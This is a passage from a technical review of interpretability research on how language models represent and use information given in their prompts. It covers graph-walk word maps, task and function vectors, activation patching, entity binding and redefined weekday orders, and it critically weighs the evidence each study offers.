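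Neither the length of the walk nor the position of the prompt explains the failure, at least for Gemma 3 27B. Lengthening the walk to 1,500 words did not help the model, which was the only one Lepori and colleagues tested this way. It also did about equally badly when they moved the whole prompt from the model's own reply to the user's message.

### A weaker map at the rule examples

Lepori and colleagues then looked at the activations for the words in the rule examples. For each model and graph, they ran 50 new prompts and averaged each word's activations separately over the last 50 words of the walk (or the last 50 pairs for a line) and over the rule examples. For each set of averages, they measured normalised Dirichlet energy, the share of the total squared distance between words' activations that comes from neighbours in the graph. This share was higher in the rule examples, so the activations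 there reflected the graph less clearly. Lepori and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were not carrying the map over to the new task.

The map may be weaker because of how the rule examples are laid out. In a walk, each word follows one of its neighbours, which is the main source of the mixing that can produce a map. In a rule example, each word follows an input or output label instead, so that source is missing whether or not the model uses the map.

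The averages at the rule examples are probably noisier too. On a 16-word grid, each word appears about three times in the last 50 words of a walk, but at most once in the rule examples of the two-step prompts. Noise adds about the same amount to every squared distance, which moves the neighbours' share towards the value it would have if the vectors did not reflect the graph. A fair comparison would need to average the same number of occurrences in both places.

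This finding is also in tension with the claim that the map is inert. If the map is weak at the rule examples, the model may fail because some of the information is missing where the model needs it, not because the model fails to use it. The map is clear at the words of the walk, earlier in the prompt, and attention heads could still read it from there. The question of whether the map is inert therefore applies to the map at those words.

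Hosseini and colleagues give a reason the change from a walk to rule examples might matter. In Gemma 2 27B, they measured how sharply the path of the activations bends from one word to the next. As grid walks grew from 64 to 1,024 words, the path became straighter. Across five context lengths, straightness correlated at 0.99 with the scores of valid neighbours. When the prompt instead contained question-and-answer pairs, such as countries and their capitals, straightness didn't track how well the model did.

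Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the model uses different mechanisms for different kinds of prompt. An adaptive world modeling prompt combines a walk with input-output pairs, so it may trigger a second mechanism that cannot use the representation built by the first. This is speculative, because Hosseini and colleagues did not test such prompts and their measurements are only correlational.

### Is the map inert?

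Calling the map inert is a causal claim, but Lepori and colleagues' evidence (the model's wrong answers and a comparison of geometry) does not directly measure what the map causes.

If the model read the map accurately and acted on it, it would usually answer correctly, so frequent wrong answers make it unlikely that the map alone determines the response. But the map could still affect the response. A model might use the map to find words near "city" and then choose the wrong one, or it might find "wing" but give more weight to a word it had just seen in a rule example. In either case the map would be deployable in the strict sense, although the model would be using it badly.

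Examining the model's errors could reveal such an influence. If wrong answers were closer to the right answer on the graph than chance would predict, even after allowing for recalled links, the model would probably be getting some information about positions. Altering the map would test this more directly.

Matsutani and colleagues intervened in this way on three Qwen3 models from Alibaba, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They used the two-step rule on five graphs, with walks of 48 to 80 words. They trained a probe to recover which words were neighbours, removed the probe's directions from the activations of the words in the walk, and repeated this 20 times. As a control, they changed the activations by the same amount in random directions at right angles to the map.

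When the prompt contained no demonstrations, as in Lepori and colleagues' main experiment, removing the map hurt performance less than the random change did in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and graph. For the smallest model on the 4×4 grid, removing the map lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 11% on average, compared with about 20% for the random change. For the largest model, removing the map slightly raised that probability on three of the five graphs.

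This is the best evidence so far that the models make little use of the map in the new task. The same procedure did relatively more damage when demonstrations came first, so it can detect at least some dependence on the map. It also compares changes of equal size, which guards against a common problem with random controls.

But the intervention left much of the map in place, and the model may have used what was left. For the smallest model on the 4×4 grid, Matsutani and colleagues measured how often a probe ranks a pair of neighbouring words above a pair that are not neighbours, where 0.5 is chance. In a middle layer, the probe scored 0.78 before the intervention, and a new probe still scored 0.70 afterwards. In the last layer, the score fell only from 0.76 to 0.71.

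The control may also do too much damage. A small random subspace contains little of an activation, so Matsutani and colleagues had to scale up the random part they removed to match the size of the map's removal. This can subtract far more than the activation had in that subspace, which may push the activation into an unusual state and do damage for that reason alone. Removing the map could then look harmless in comparison even if the model used it to some extent.

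They also measured only the probability of the correct answer. If the map mostly helped the model choose plausible wrong answers, this measure could miss the map's influence.

The evidence therefore supports only the claim that, in the open models tested so far, the map contributes little to correct answers in adaptive world modeling when there are no demonstrations. This is weaker than saying the map is inert. For next-word prediction after an interruption, nobody has yet shown even that the map contributes little, because a failure to recall word pairs would explain the result equally well.

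### Reasoning models in 2025

Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models could work out the graph in their written reasoning, without using a map in their activations. Each prompt contained a walk of 1,500 words, or 1,500 pairs for lines. The Gemini models could write up to 5,000 tokens of reasoning, and the GPT-5 models had no fixed limit.

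Many of these models did much better than the open ones, and some reached respectable accuracy on lines for the one-step and two-step rules. Their accuracy fell drastically on grids.

Part of the contrast comes from the guessing baselines, which are much higher on lines than on grids. Lines are also easier to reconstruct in writing. A model can start with neighboring pairs, such as "city" and "ink", then "ink" and "toy", and keep adding words to the chain until it reaches the end. On a grid, it has to fit many overlapping chains into one layout.

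Both Gemini models scored at or near 100% when the prompt stated the coordinates, so they could apply the rule itself. Lepori and colleagues also gave them 1,000 walks on grids and asked them to describe the underlying structure. The models usually, but not always, described a grid of the right size. An answer counted as correct if it mentioned a 4×4 or 5×5 grid, even if it put the words in the wrong places, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model had located each word on the grid.

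Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the rule examples map one position to another, improved their accuracy but did not make it perfect. Lepori and colleagues take this as further evidence that a representation of the graph helps reasoning models solve the task. But the hint also specifies what kind of rule to look for, so it could help even if the models' representation of the graph stayed the same.

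All of these models except Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted the next word in a walk well. They did especially well on grids, which surprised Lepori and colleagues. The models might have done this by repeating the word before the last one. That word is always a valid next word in a grid walk, but in a list of random pairs from a line it usually belongs to a different pair, so repeating it would often be wrong.

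Lepori and colleagues also tried restricting the written reasoning. They could switch it off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but could only limit it to 128 tokens in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The limit usually made Pro worse at both tasks. Flash's results without reasoning were mixed, but it often improved a great deal, most clearly when predicting the next word on a line.

They suggest that Flash, without written reasoning, may have had to rely on its internal representations and may have been able to use them in this narrow setting. But the improvement could equally come from recalling word pairs, a good strategy for next-word prediction that a long, mistaken chain of reasoning could override. These models' activations are not public, so outside researchers cannot intervene on them to test either explanation.

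### Newer models

In the conference version of their paper, published in July 2026, Lepori and colleagues write that "even the most performant LLMs cannot reliably leverage novel patterns presented in-context". They based this conclusion on models from 2025, and later results qualify it.

In September 2026, Matsutani and colleagues reported tests of three newer closed models: GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus. They used the two-step rule on the same five graphs, with 300 prompts per graph. To prevent written reasoning, they told the models to reply with one word from a list of allowed answers, capped each reply at 16 tokens, and set the reasoning effort to low for Gemini and to none for the other two.

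With 32 demonstrations in the prompt, GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80%. The strongest models of 2026 can therefore sometimes solve a task on grids, without written reasoning, that the reasoning models of 2025 failed. But the newer models also had demonstrations, shorter walks and a list of possible answers, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the models themselves.

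Elimination does not account for all of this success. Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the words of the final walk, which hides which words are neighbours but leaves the same candidates to eliminate. The closed models did clearly worse on the shuffled walks, so they were using the order of the words.

A model could find the right answer from links between words alone, without a map. Matsutani and colleagues left out prompts in which the answer appeared exactly two places before or after the input word in the walk, so a model could not copy it from there. But it could still recall that "air" is next to "city" and "wing" is next to "air", and combine these links to get from "city" to "wing". It could then use the rule examples to choose among the words it reached this way.

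## Is a task inferred from examples held in a representation the model uses?

A word map captures an arrangement that is new to the model and given in its prompt. In-context examples usually have the simpler role of showing the model which familiar task to perform, such as giving a word's opposite or translating it into French. For many such tasks, the model uses a representation of the task. When researchers copy an activation from a prompt with examples into one without them, the model performs the task. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the word map. But researchers can also decode the task at many tokens whose activations have little effect when copied, and some tasks do not transfer through a single vector.

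### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the right answer is "Yellow". To extract the task vector, they replaced "Corn" with a dummy word, "Plum", ran the model on the new prompt, and saved the activation at the last arrow after one of the middle layers. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone, replaced the arrow's activation at the same layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run.

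The dummy word makes it possible to tell whether the saved activation carries a rule or only an answer. If it carried only an answer, the model would give the colour of a plum. To answer "Yellow", the later layers have to combine a rule from the saved activation with the word "Corn", which is still available to them through attention.

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks on seven models with up to 30 billion parameters. They chose the layer that worked best on separate prompts. With the task vector in place of examples, the models kept about 80–90% of their accuracy with examples. With neither the vector nor examples, they reached only 10–20%.

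This shows that the later layers can use the vector, but not that they rely on it when the examples are also available. Hendel and colleagues therefore inserted task vectors into prompts that contained examples of a different task. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. It followed the vector 77% of the time when the vector was for capital letters and the examples were for "next letter", and 78% when the vector was for "first item in the list" and the examples were for "last item". The later layers mostly followed the vector, even though they could have recovered the original task from the examples.

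### Function vectors

At about the same time, Todd, Li and colleagues looked for the attention heads that bring the task to the last token (*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, 2023). They shuffled the answers in each prompt so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task. Then they replaced one head's output at the last token with its average over intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The head's score is this rise averaged over tasks and prompts.

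For GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, they kept the ten best of 448 heads. The function vector for a task t is the sum of these heads' average outputs on intact prompts:

v_t = Σ ā_j(t), summed over the selected heads j

They added this vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the network. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, in per cent.

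| Model | Prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No examples | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-J | Shuffled examples | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | No examples | 8.2 | 83.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | Shuffled examples | 52.3 | 96.5 |

These figures cover only words the model got right when given ten proper examples. Adding the whole average activation instead of the selected heads' outputs gave GPT-J a score of just 9.5% without examples, so choosing the heads made a large difference.

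The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word [test word], it usually means", GPT-J produced the test word's opposite 0.3% of the time. Adding the function vector for opposites raised this to 67.7%. The effect fell sharply when Todd and colleagues added the vector in late layers, which suggests that the vector triggers further computation instead of directly raising the scores of particular words.

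Adding a function vector tests whether it is sufficient for the task, while *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tested whether the heads that produce it are necessary. Some heads score highly both as function-vector heads and as induction heads, so the study ablated the top function-vector heads that were not among the top 2% of induction heads, and vice versa. It concludes that function-vector heads drive in-context learning. In graph tracing, by contrast, recalling earlier pairs accounts for most of the accuracy, but recall alone cannot supply an answer like "Yellow" if that word appears nowhere in the prompt.

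Together, the insertion and ablation results are good evidence that the model can use the task representation. It is less clear whether the model can use it flexibly. When a researcher inserts a function vector into a prompt quite unlike its original one, the vector can affect the answer, but the model might fail to carry the vector to a new task by itself.

### How closely the vector is tied to the prompt's format

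*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared function vectors for seven relations, such as opposites and cause and effect, with each relation written as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The vector for opposites therefore represents something closer to "give the opposite in this format" than the idea of an opposite alone.

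Opiełka and colleagues also searched for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, even if the prompts had different formats. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. These heads were in similar layers to the function-vector heads, but the two sets had almost no heads in common. In each of the four models, no head was in the top five of both kinds.

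In one example of this difference, Llama 3.1 70B received a prompt that mixed examples of opposites with examples of French translation, followed by the word "salty". A function vector taken from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One taken from French prompts instead raised the probability of fragments of French words, and one taken from multiple-choice prompts raised that of an opening bracket by 53 points. The concept vectors from all three formats raised the probability of "sweet", by 35 to 54 points.

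Later layers can respond to the format-independent information, but Opiełka and colleagues conclude that it is distinct from what drives the model's performance, because patching the heads that carry it had little effect. However, they patched one head at a time, which can miss information that several heads carry redundantly. Their result shows that the most abstract representation of a task need not be the one with the largest effect on performance, but it doesn't show that the abstract representation has no effect.

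### Where the task is decodable and where it transfers

Hendel and colleagues took their vectors from the last token before the answer. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, examined the other tokens. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and prompts in which each example had the form "Q: true A: false". The tokens "Q", "A", the two colons and the line break between question and answer appear in every prompt, whatever the task, so they are good places to compare representations.

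Li and colleagues trained linear probes at each of these tokens to tell 14 simple tasks apart. Once the prompt contained at least one full example, the probes were almost perfect at every token, compared with about 7% accuracy for guessing. Part of this accuracy could come from vocabulary, since a prompt about countries uses different words from one about fruit. But accuracy stayed high on nine list tasks that all drew on the same words.

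They then copied the activation at each token onto the same token in a prompt without examples. Activations from the colon after "A", just before the answer, transferred the task well for 12 of the 14 tasks. Those from other tokens transferred almost nothing in most tasks. The task can therefore be transferred from each answer colon but mostly not from the "Q" that follows, even though it stays decodable throughout. Activations taken after more examples also transferred the task better, roughly in step with the model's own performance.

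Li and colleagues call the persistent signal "inert", but they tested only whether one activation is sufficient by itself, by copying it onto the "Q" of an empty prompt. In a normal prompt, the answer colon can draw on tokens from many examples at once, so each token might contribute without being sufficient. They didn't remove the signal from the other tokens to see whether accuracy fell.

Some of their other results also suggest that the signal has some effect. Copying the activation from the colon after "Q" onto the answer colon partly restored the task. Probes trained on the other format tokens also recognised the task at the answer colon, every time for simple tasks and 75–81% of the time for list operations such as reversing the order of words. So the signal that persists through the prompt is also present at the answer colon, though it only partly overlaps with the main directions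 in which the transferable vectors differ.

### Tasks that one vector does not carry

The two simple tasks that transferred poorly in Gemma 3 were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. For example, "snake, gold, indigo" contains two colours. All three models got much better at counting with more examples. But even after 32 examples, the task vector recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave.

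Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to track intermediate results, which a single activation may not capture. This may be right for counting, but it cannot be the only obstacle, because transfer in the Qwen3 models was also poor for translating into French and for picking the first of five words. Picking the first word hardly requires intermediate results.

A vector's effect can also fade before the answer is complete. Li and colleagues gave the model prompts that combined tasks, such as giving the opposite of the first word, the capital of the second and the French for the third, so that "upper, Greece, artists" became "lower, Athens, artistes". The vector from the colon before the answer supported the first part but not the later ones. Part of the transferable information for those parts was at the comma before each one. Replacing the activation at that comma with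 one from a matching comma gave 30–46% accuracy on the next part in the Gemma models, compared with under 1% when the replacement came from the colon. This effect also lasted for only one part, and accuracy on anything after it was below 1%.

A single vector still works poorly for some tasks in newer experiments. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, tested task vectors on Qwen3-8B. The vector gave 94.5% accuracy at putting text in capitals, but only 9.4% at reversing a sequence and 9.4% at removing duplicates. With eight examples in the prompt, the model reached 67.2% at reversing a sequence and 76.6% at removing duplicates.

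They trace the failure to how attention works. Let w be the share of a head's attention that falls outside the examples, u′ the output the head would have if it could not see the examples, and b what it takes from them. The head's actual output is then

u = w u′ + b

If a head puts 70% of its attention on the examples, w is 0.3. The examples therefore add to the head's output and also shrink what the head takes from the rest of the prompt. A fixed vector cannot reproduce this shrinking, because u′ depends on the new input.

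Xiong and colleagues averaged w and b over prompts and applied them at every layer and token of a prompt without examples, including the tokens the model generated. This raised accuracy to 60.2% on reversing and 65.6% on removing duplicates. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, accuracy on reversing fell from 39.1% to 8.6% when w and b were not applied at the input tokens. So when a single vector fails to transfer a task, the information may be spread over several positions and layers, all of which the model uses.

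### Changing the task while the examples remain

Cheng and Zhang (2026) argue in *Single-Position Intervention Fails* that no single position holds the task. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five examples of one task and tried to make it perform another by copying in activations from prompts for that other task. Their eight tasks included writing a word in capitals, repeating it, counting its letters and giving its opposite.

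From layer 4 on, a simple probe at the last token of the final example identified the task 100% of the time. Replacing the activation there transferred the source task in 0% of cases at all 28 layers. Replacing the first token of the new input also transferred it in 0% of cases.

They then replaced many activations at once at layer 8, in prompts whose examples repeated a word. The new activations came from a task of writing words in capital letters, so success meant turning "cat" into "CAT" instead of "cat cat". Replacing the activations at every token in the examples succeeded in 96% of 50 cases. Replacing only those at the examples' outputs succeeded in 94%, and replacing only those at the inputs never succeeded. Random activations of the same size had no effect.

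The 96% comes from one favourable pair of tasks. Cheng and Zhang report an average of 16.7% over all 56 pairs, but the individual results in their appendix average 12.3%. Only seven pairs reached 50%. One of these transferred "capital letters" into a task about doubling numbers. A number has no capital form, so the model could pass by copying the number it was given.

Cheng and Zhang also damaged activations, without trying to change the task, to find out which positions the model needs. Adding strong noise to the last token of the final example did not lower accuracy at any layer. Setting that activation to zero or to random values at layer 14 did not lower it either. We would expect this if the information were redundant, since the other four examples were still intact.

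Adding noise at the first token of the new input lowered accuracy by 53–100% at layers up to 14, but by at most 7% from layer 16 onward. Cheng and Zhang conclude that this position is necessary for carrying the task. But that position also holds the word the model has to transform. If noise obscures "cat", the model cannot write it in capitals even if it has inferred the task correctly. A better test would remove the task information from that position but leave the word intact.

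### Do the two studies conflict?

The studies seem to disagree, because Li and colleagues transfer a task with one activation and Cheng and Zhang say that this fails. Their experiments differ in which token they patch and in whether the receiving prompt contains examples of another task. The conflict test by Hendel and colleagues helps show which difference matters.

| Study | Activation replaced | Examples in the receiving prompt | Result |
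|---|---|---|---|
| Hendel and colleagues | Last token before the answer | None | 80–90% of the accuracy with examples |
| Hendel and colleagues | Last token before the answer | Of another task | New task in 77–95% of cases |
| Li and colleagues | Colon before the answer | None | Good transfer in 12 of 14 tasks |
| Li and colleagues | Other format tokens | None | Almost no transfer in most tasks |
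| Cheng and Zhang | Last token of the final example | Of another task | 0% |
| Cheng and Zhang | All output tokens, layer 8 | Of another task | 94% for one pair of tasks |

One activation can override examples that remain in the prompt, provided it comes from the last token before the answer. Cheng and Zhang never patched that token. Their single-position interventions failed at positions where Li and colleagues would also expect little transfer, so the two sets of results are compatible. The results don't support the general claim in the title *Single-Position Intervention Fails*.

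These results also fit a simple sequence in which information about the task is spread over the examples' outputs in the early layers, then gathered by attention heads at the last token before the answer in the middle layers. A researcher can therefore change the task by altering the representations at all the example outputs early on, or by replacing the one at the last token later. Altering the representation at only one output does little because the others still carry the information.

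Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, provide more direct evidence for the gathering step. In Gemma 2 2B, they blocked attention so that the last token could attend to only one example and the new input, and extracted a function vector for each example in turn. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the function vector for the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Inserting the sum into prompts without examples also recovered most of the full vector's effect. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) had earlier conjectured that task vectors are linear combinations of the examples.

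The function-vector heads weight the examples unequally, attending more to those that fit only one task than to those that fit two. For instance, an example whose output is the same as its input might illustrate either copying or a change of letters that happens to leave that word unchanged.

A sum of this kind may also explain a result that Cheng and Zhang take as evidence of a threshold. Replacing ten of about 19 output tokens transferred the task only 10% of the time on average, while replacing all of them did so 90% of the time. But they counted only the model's final answers, which would switch abruptly once the source task outweighed the other, even if its share of the sum rose smoothly. Measuring the logit difference between the two answers would show whether the change is gradual.

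The missing test is to patch the activation at the last colon in Cheng and Zhang's prompts, one layer at a time. If the sequence is right, patching a single activation from the middle layers should transfer the task in these prompts too, at least for the pairs that already transfer when all the outputs are replaced.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gives more graded evidence that models use such sums. It replaced only the part of the activation in the subspace spanned by the task vectors, inserting randomly chosen mixtures of tasks. It then compared the model's predictions with those expected for each mixture, using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. In one experiment, the divergence fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When the vectors spanned the same plane but pointed to the wrong tasks, it stayed between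 0.14 and 0.20. The model was therefore responding to the activation's position within the subspace, not just to a disturbance there.

### Recognising the task and remembering the pairs

Examples can convey both a type of task and particular facts. From "Tim → basketball", a model might learn that names go with sports and that Tim goes with basketball. In *Task Schema and Binding*, Kim (2025) calls the task type the schema and the particular fact the binding, and argues that models handle them through separate mechanisms.

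To transfer the schema, Kim took the output of a late MLP at the last token of a prompt that paired names with foods and inserted it into a prompt that paired names with sports. This raised the probability of food words in every trial. To transfer a binding, Kim used two prompts about sports, one pairing Tim with basketball and the other pairing him with tennis. Kim replaced the tennis prompt's whole residual stream at the last token after layer 22 with the one from the basketball prompt. The model then answered "basketball" instead of "tennis" in 62% of cases.

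Kim calls this a double dissociation, meaning that each of two interventions changes one function and spares the other, but the experiments do not establish one. The residual stream already contains the outputs of earlier MLPs, so the binding patch would probably carry the schema as well. The test could not detect this because both prompts showed the same kind of task. The two percentages also measure different things. Any rise in food words counted as a success for the schema, while a success for the binding required a change in the model's top answer.

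Both patches also come very late in the model (after layer 22 of 24 for the binding, in OPT-1.3B), so they may just copy nearly finished predictions of "basketball" or of food words. Kim is also inconsistent about whether bindings transfer better when the model already gives the answer a high probability, reporting 83.3% for likely answers in one place and 41.7% in another. The distinction between schema and binding is useful, but these results are weak evidence that a model keeps the two separate.

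### Inferring an answer and putting it into words

A better-designed experiment separates how a model works out an answer from how it chooses the word for it. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (Tao, Chen and Liu, 2024) used tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In some prompts, the examples labelled the two possible answers "true" and "false", while in others they used arbitrary words, such as "cat" for true and "dog" for false.

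Tao and colleagues copied the activation at the last token of one prompt into a second prompt, at the same layer. The prompts might end with different pairs of sentences, where the correct answer is "true" for the first and "dog" for the second. If the activation carries nothing useful yet, the model should still answer "dog". If it carries the word "true" itself, the model should answer "true". But if it carries the answer in a form that does not depend on the labels, the later layers should convert it to "cat", the second prompt's label for the same answer.

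In Gemma-7B, all three outcomes occurred, in that order. Patching layers 1–17 mostly left the model's answer as "dog". Patching layers 18–20 switched it to "cat" at least 70% of the time in nearly all settings. From layer 21 on, "true" gradually replaced "cat". Three other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern.

The model could also answer "cat" if the copied activation only described the first prompt's sentences and the later layers solved the task themselves. To test this, Tao and colleagues gave the first prompt a different task, such as classifying the kind of text, and kept the labels the same in both prompts. The receiving prompt then got information about the first prompt's task only through the copied activation. The model's answers began to follow that task at about the same layer as before, so the activation must already have contained an answer. This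 control is less clean than the main experiment because the success rates varied between tasks and the prompts needed explicit instructions.

The model can therefore use the middle-layer representation of the answer in a prompt with different labels from the original. This flexibility is modest, since the receiving prompt still asks for a choice between two labelled answers. The answer was less clearly separated from its label on a news dataset with more than two topics, where the original label often determined the output from an earlier layer. Open-ended questions would be even harder to test because they have no fixed set of labels to swap.

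## Do relations and quantities learned from the prompt drive the model's answers?

Besides showing a model which task to do, a prompt can supply facts, such as which person lives where, what comes after Monday, or how large the numbers in a series tend to be. Researchers have decoded such facts from activations and changed the model's answers by editing those activations, so models clearly use some of this information. But most of these edits swap one item for another, which shows that the model uses the item without showing that it uses the arrangement the item belongs to.

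### Which attribute belongs to which name

Suppose a prompt places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", the model has to connect Bob with Thailand, and only the prompt supplies that connection. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model marks the members of each pair. On their account, the activation for country a in pair k is

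f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) represents the country and b(k) marks the pair. Names get marks too, and the model answers by finding the country whose mark matches Bob's.

To test this in LLaMA 30B, they subtracted the first country's activation from the second's and averaged the difference over 500 samples. Averaging cancels what is specific to each country and leaves b(1) − b(0). They then added this vector to the activations at "France" and subtracted it from those at "Thailand", which swapped b(0) and b(1) between the two countries.

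Accuracy fell from 99–100% to 0–3%. A score near zero means the model was systematically swapping the answers, because a model that had merely broken down would score about 50% when choosing between two countries. Exchanging the names' marks had the same effect, and exchanging both sets brought accuracy back to 97–99%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The marks also work across tasks. When Feng and Steinhardt erased them from prompts with three pairs, accuracy fell to about chance (33%). They then added marks taken from other tasks. Marks from a task about coloured shapes raised accuracy to 71%, compared with 88% for the original task's marks and 31% for random vectors. Marks from a task about short biographies raised it to only 47%, and the model used a different mechanism for one question-answering task.

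These prompts contained only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on longer lists. They designed the test so that three possible mechanisms would predict different answers. In the first prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the first.

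If that activation carries a position in the list (second), the model should answer "jam". If it carries the name in the question, the model should answer "ale", because Ann loves ale in the first prompt. If it carries a pointer to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie". If it carries nothing useful, the model should still answer "tea".

All three changes occurred. In Gemma 2 2B, with 20 entries in the list, position determined the answer near the start and end but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where the other two mechanisms mattered more. The model also often chose an entry close to the copied position, as if it used the position only approximately.

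The patch could have produced "pie" by copying a finished answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second prompt whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the first. Patching at the original layer did not produce "cod", but patching one layer later did. The activation at the earlier layer therefore seems to hold a pointer that works only if the word is in the prompt. Few of the experiments on word maps distinguish a finished prediction from the information used to make it this well.

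They also fitted a formula that combines the three mechanisms. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its predictions scored 0.95 against the model's averaged output probabilities, while a formula with a single exact position scored 0.44. Much of that gap comes from treating position as exact, since a formula that uses only position scores about 0.76 if it lets position blur into neighbouring entries. The formulas were fitted to averages over many patches, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the combined formula predicts individual answers.

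*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) instead describes an activation as a combination of items bound to roles. In OLMo 2 13B, patches built from this description had nearly the same effects as ordinary activation patches. This supports the description, but any sufficiently accurate reconstruction of the activations would pass the same test.

Binding is still the clearest case of a model using a relation that only the prompt supplies. Lepori and colleagues found that models failed when an interruption separated a random walk from the answer, but models can answer correctly in binding tasks, where a question separates the facts from the answer. One difference is that the binding question repeats the name to look up, whereas after the interruption the model had to find the last word of the walk.

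### An order stated as a rule

In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) gave models a new order for the days of the week, such as one beginning "Wednesday, Monday". The prompt stated that this was the only valid order and that the normal one did not apply, but it contained no solved examples. They tested models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 families and Llama 3.1 8B.

To see which order the activations followed, they asked about each day in 36 ways, such as "What is 2 steps after Monday?", and averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt. They took these from a layer three quarters of the way through the model. After subtracting the average over all days, they computed the dissimilarity between each pair of days:

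D_ij = 1 − cos(c_i, c_j)

Here c_i is the average for day i. They compared these values with the number of steps between the days on a ring:

T_ij = min(|i − j|, 7 − |i − j|)

The score is the rank correlation between D and T over the 21 pairs of days. It is high if days that are close in the stated order have similar activations. Replacing the stated positions with calendar positions gives a second score for the same activations.

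The causal test replaced the activation at the day in the question with the activation for another day from the same prompt. If the question was what follows Monday and the new activation came from Friday, the model should name the day after Friday, which is the stated successor under the redefined calendar and Saturday under the normal one. The table gives the scores for the redefined calendar and the share of these patches that worked under each calendar, at the best layer for each. A patch would work by chance 14% of the time.

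| Model | Score for stated order | Score for calendar order | Patches that worked, redefined calendar | Patches that worked, normal calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 31B | 0.87 | −0.03 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 12B | 0.81 | −0.03 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma E4B | 0.72 | 0.06 | 89% | 48% |
| Gemma E2B | 0.60 | −0.06 | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.67 | −0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 9B | 0.10 | 0.44 | 89% | 100% |
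| Qwen 4B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 73% | 100% |

The stated order clearly outweighs the calendar order in the largest models. The effect is weaker in the smaller ones, and in Qwen 9B it reverses for weekdays but not for months, where the model scored 0.60 for the stated order and 0.19 for the calendar. Llama 3.1 8B formed almost no map of the stated weekday order (0.08).

The controls for the patch are good. In Gemma 31B, random vectors of the same length succeeded only at chance. In the three largest models, the patch also worked close to halfway through the network, where writing the same vector one token away had little effect. In the smaller models, it worked only in early layers, where replacing the activation at "Monday" amounts to changing the word in the question.

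David and Fomin conclude that the model uses the map and that the answer is "a computation, not a lookup". Their patch rules out a fixed table learned in training, since the same swap gives different answers under the two calendars. But the model could still look up the answer in the prompt, which states the order. An attention head that found "Friday" in the list and copied the next entry would pass the test without any ring. Graph tracing has the same problem, because an edit meant to move a word across the map may change the word's identity instead of its position. David and Fomin acknowledge that they have not identified which direction in the activations has the effect.

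Qwen 9B's late-layer activations followed the calendar more than the stated order, yet 89% of its patched answers followed the stated order. A model can apparently name the next day correctly without a clear ring for the new order, so the ring may not matter for these questions.

Questions about moves of several steps would need the ring more, and the large models do poorly on them when they have to answer at once. Gemma 31B always named the next day correctly, but its accuracy over one to six steps was only 57%, which implies about 48% for two to six steps. Qwen 27B's accuracy over one to six steps was 44%. Both models answered nearly all of the same questions correctly for the normal calendar, and both reached at least 99% on the new order when the prompt made them write out each step. So a clear ring for the new order was not enough for the models to make moves of several steps reliably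 when answering at once.

The ring also appeared, less strongly, in prompts that only mentioned a day or asked for a short story. This suggests that it doesn't only represent the answer the model is about to give. But a story that mentions Monday rarely depends on which day follows it in a redefined week, so the ring may well have no effect on the model's output in those prompts.

David and Fomin also arranged the same seven days in a tree by stating which day was the parent of which. The days' activations then grouped by level in the tree. But in a larger tree of unrelated nouns, the activations of parents and their children were further apart than those of any other pairs. The activations therefore represented levels much better than parent-child links. David and Fomin did not run the patching test on trees.

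### Does stating a structure make it easier to use?

Park and colleagues taught a new order of weekdays through example pairs, but the calendar circle remained the most prominent pattern in the activations for the day words. David and Fomin suggest that their own result differs partly because they stated the order as a rule. That may be right, but they also measured activations at the end of the question instead of at the day words. In Gemma 31B, even when the rule was stated, the activation at the day word followed the calendar, and activations followed the new order only later in the question.

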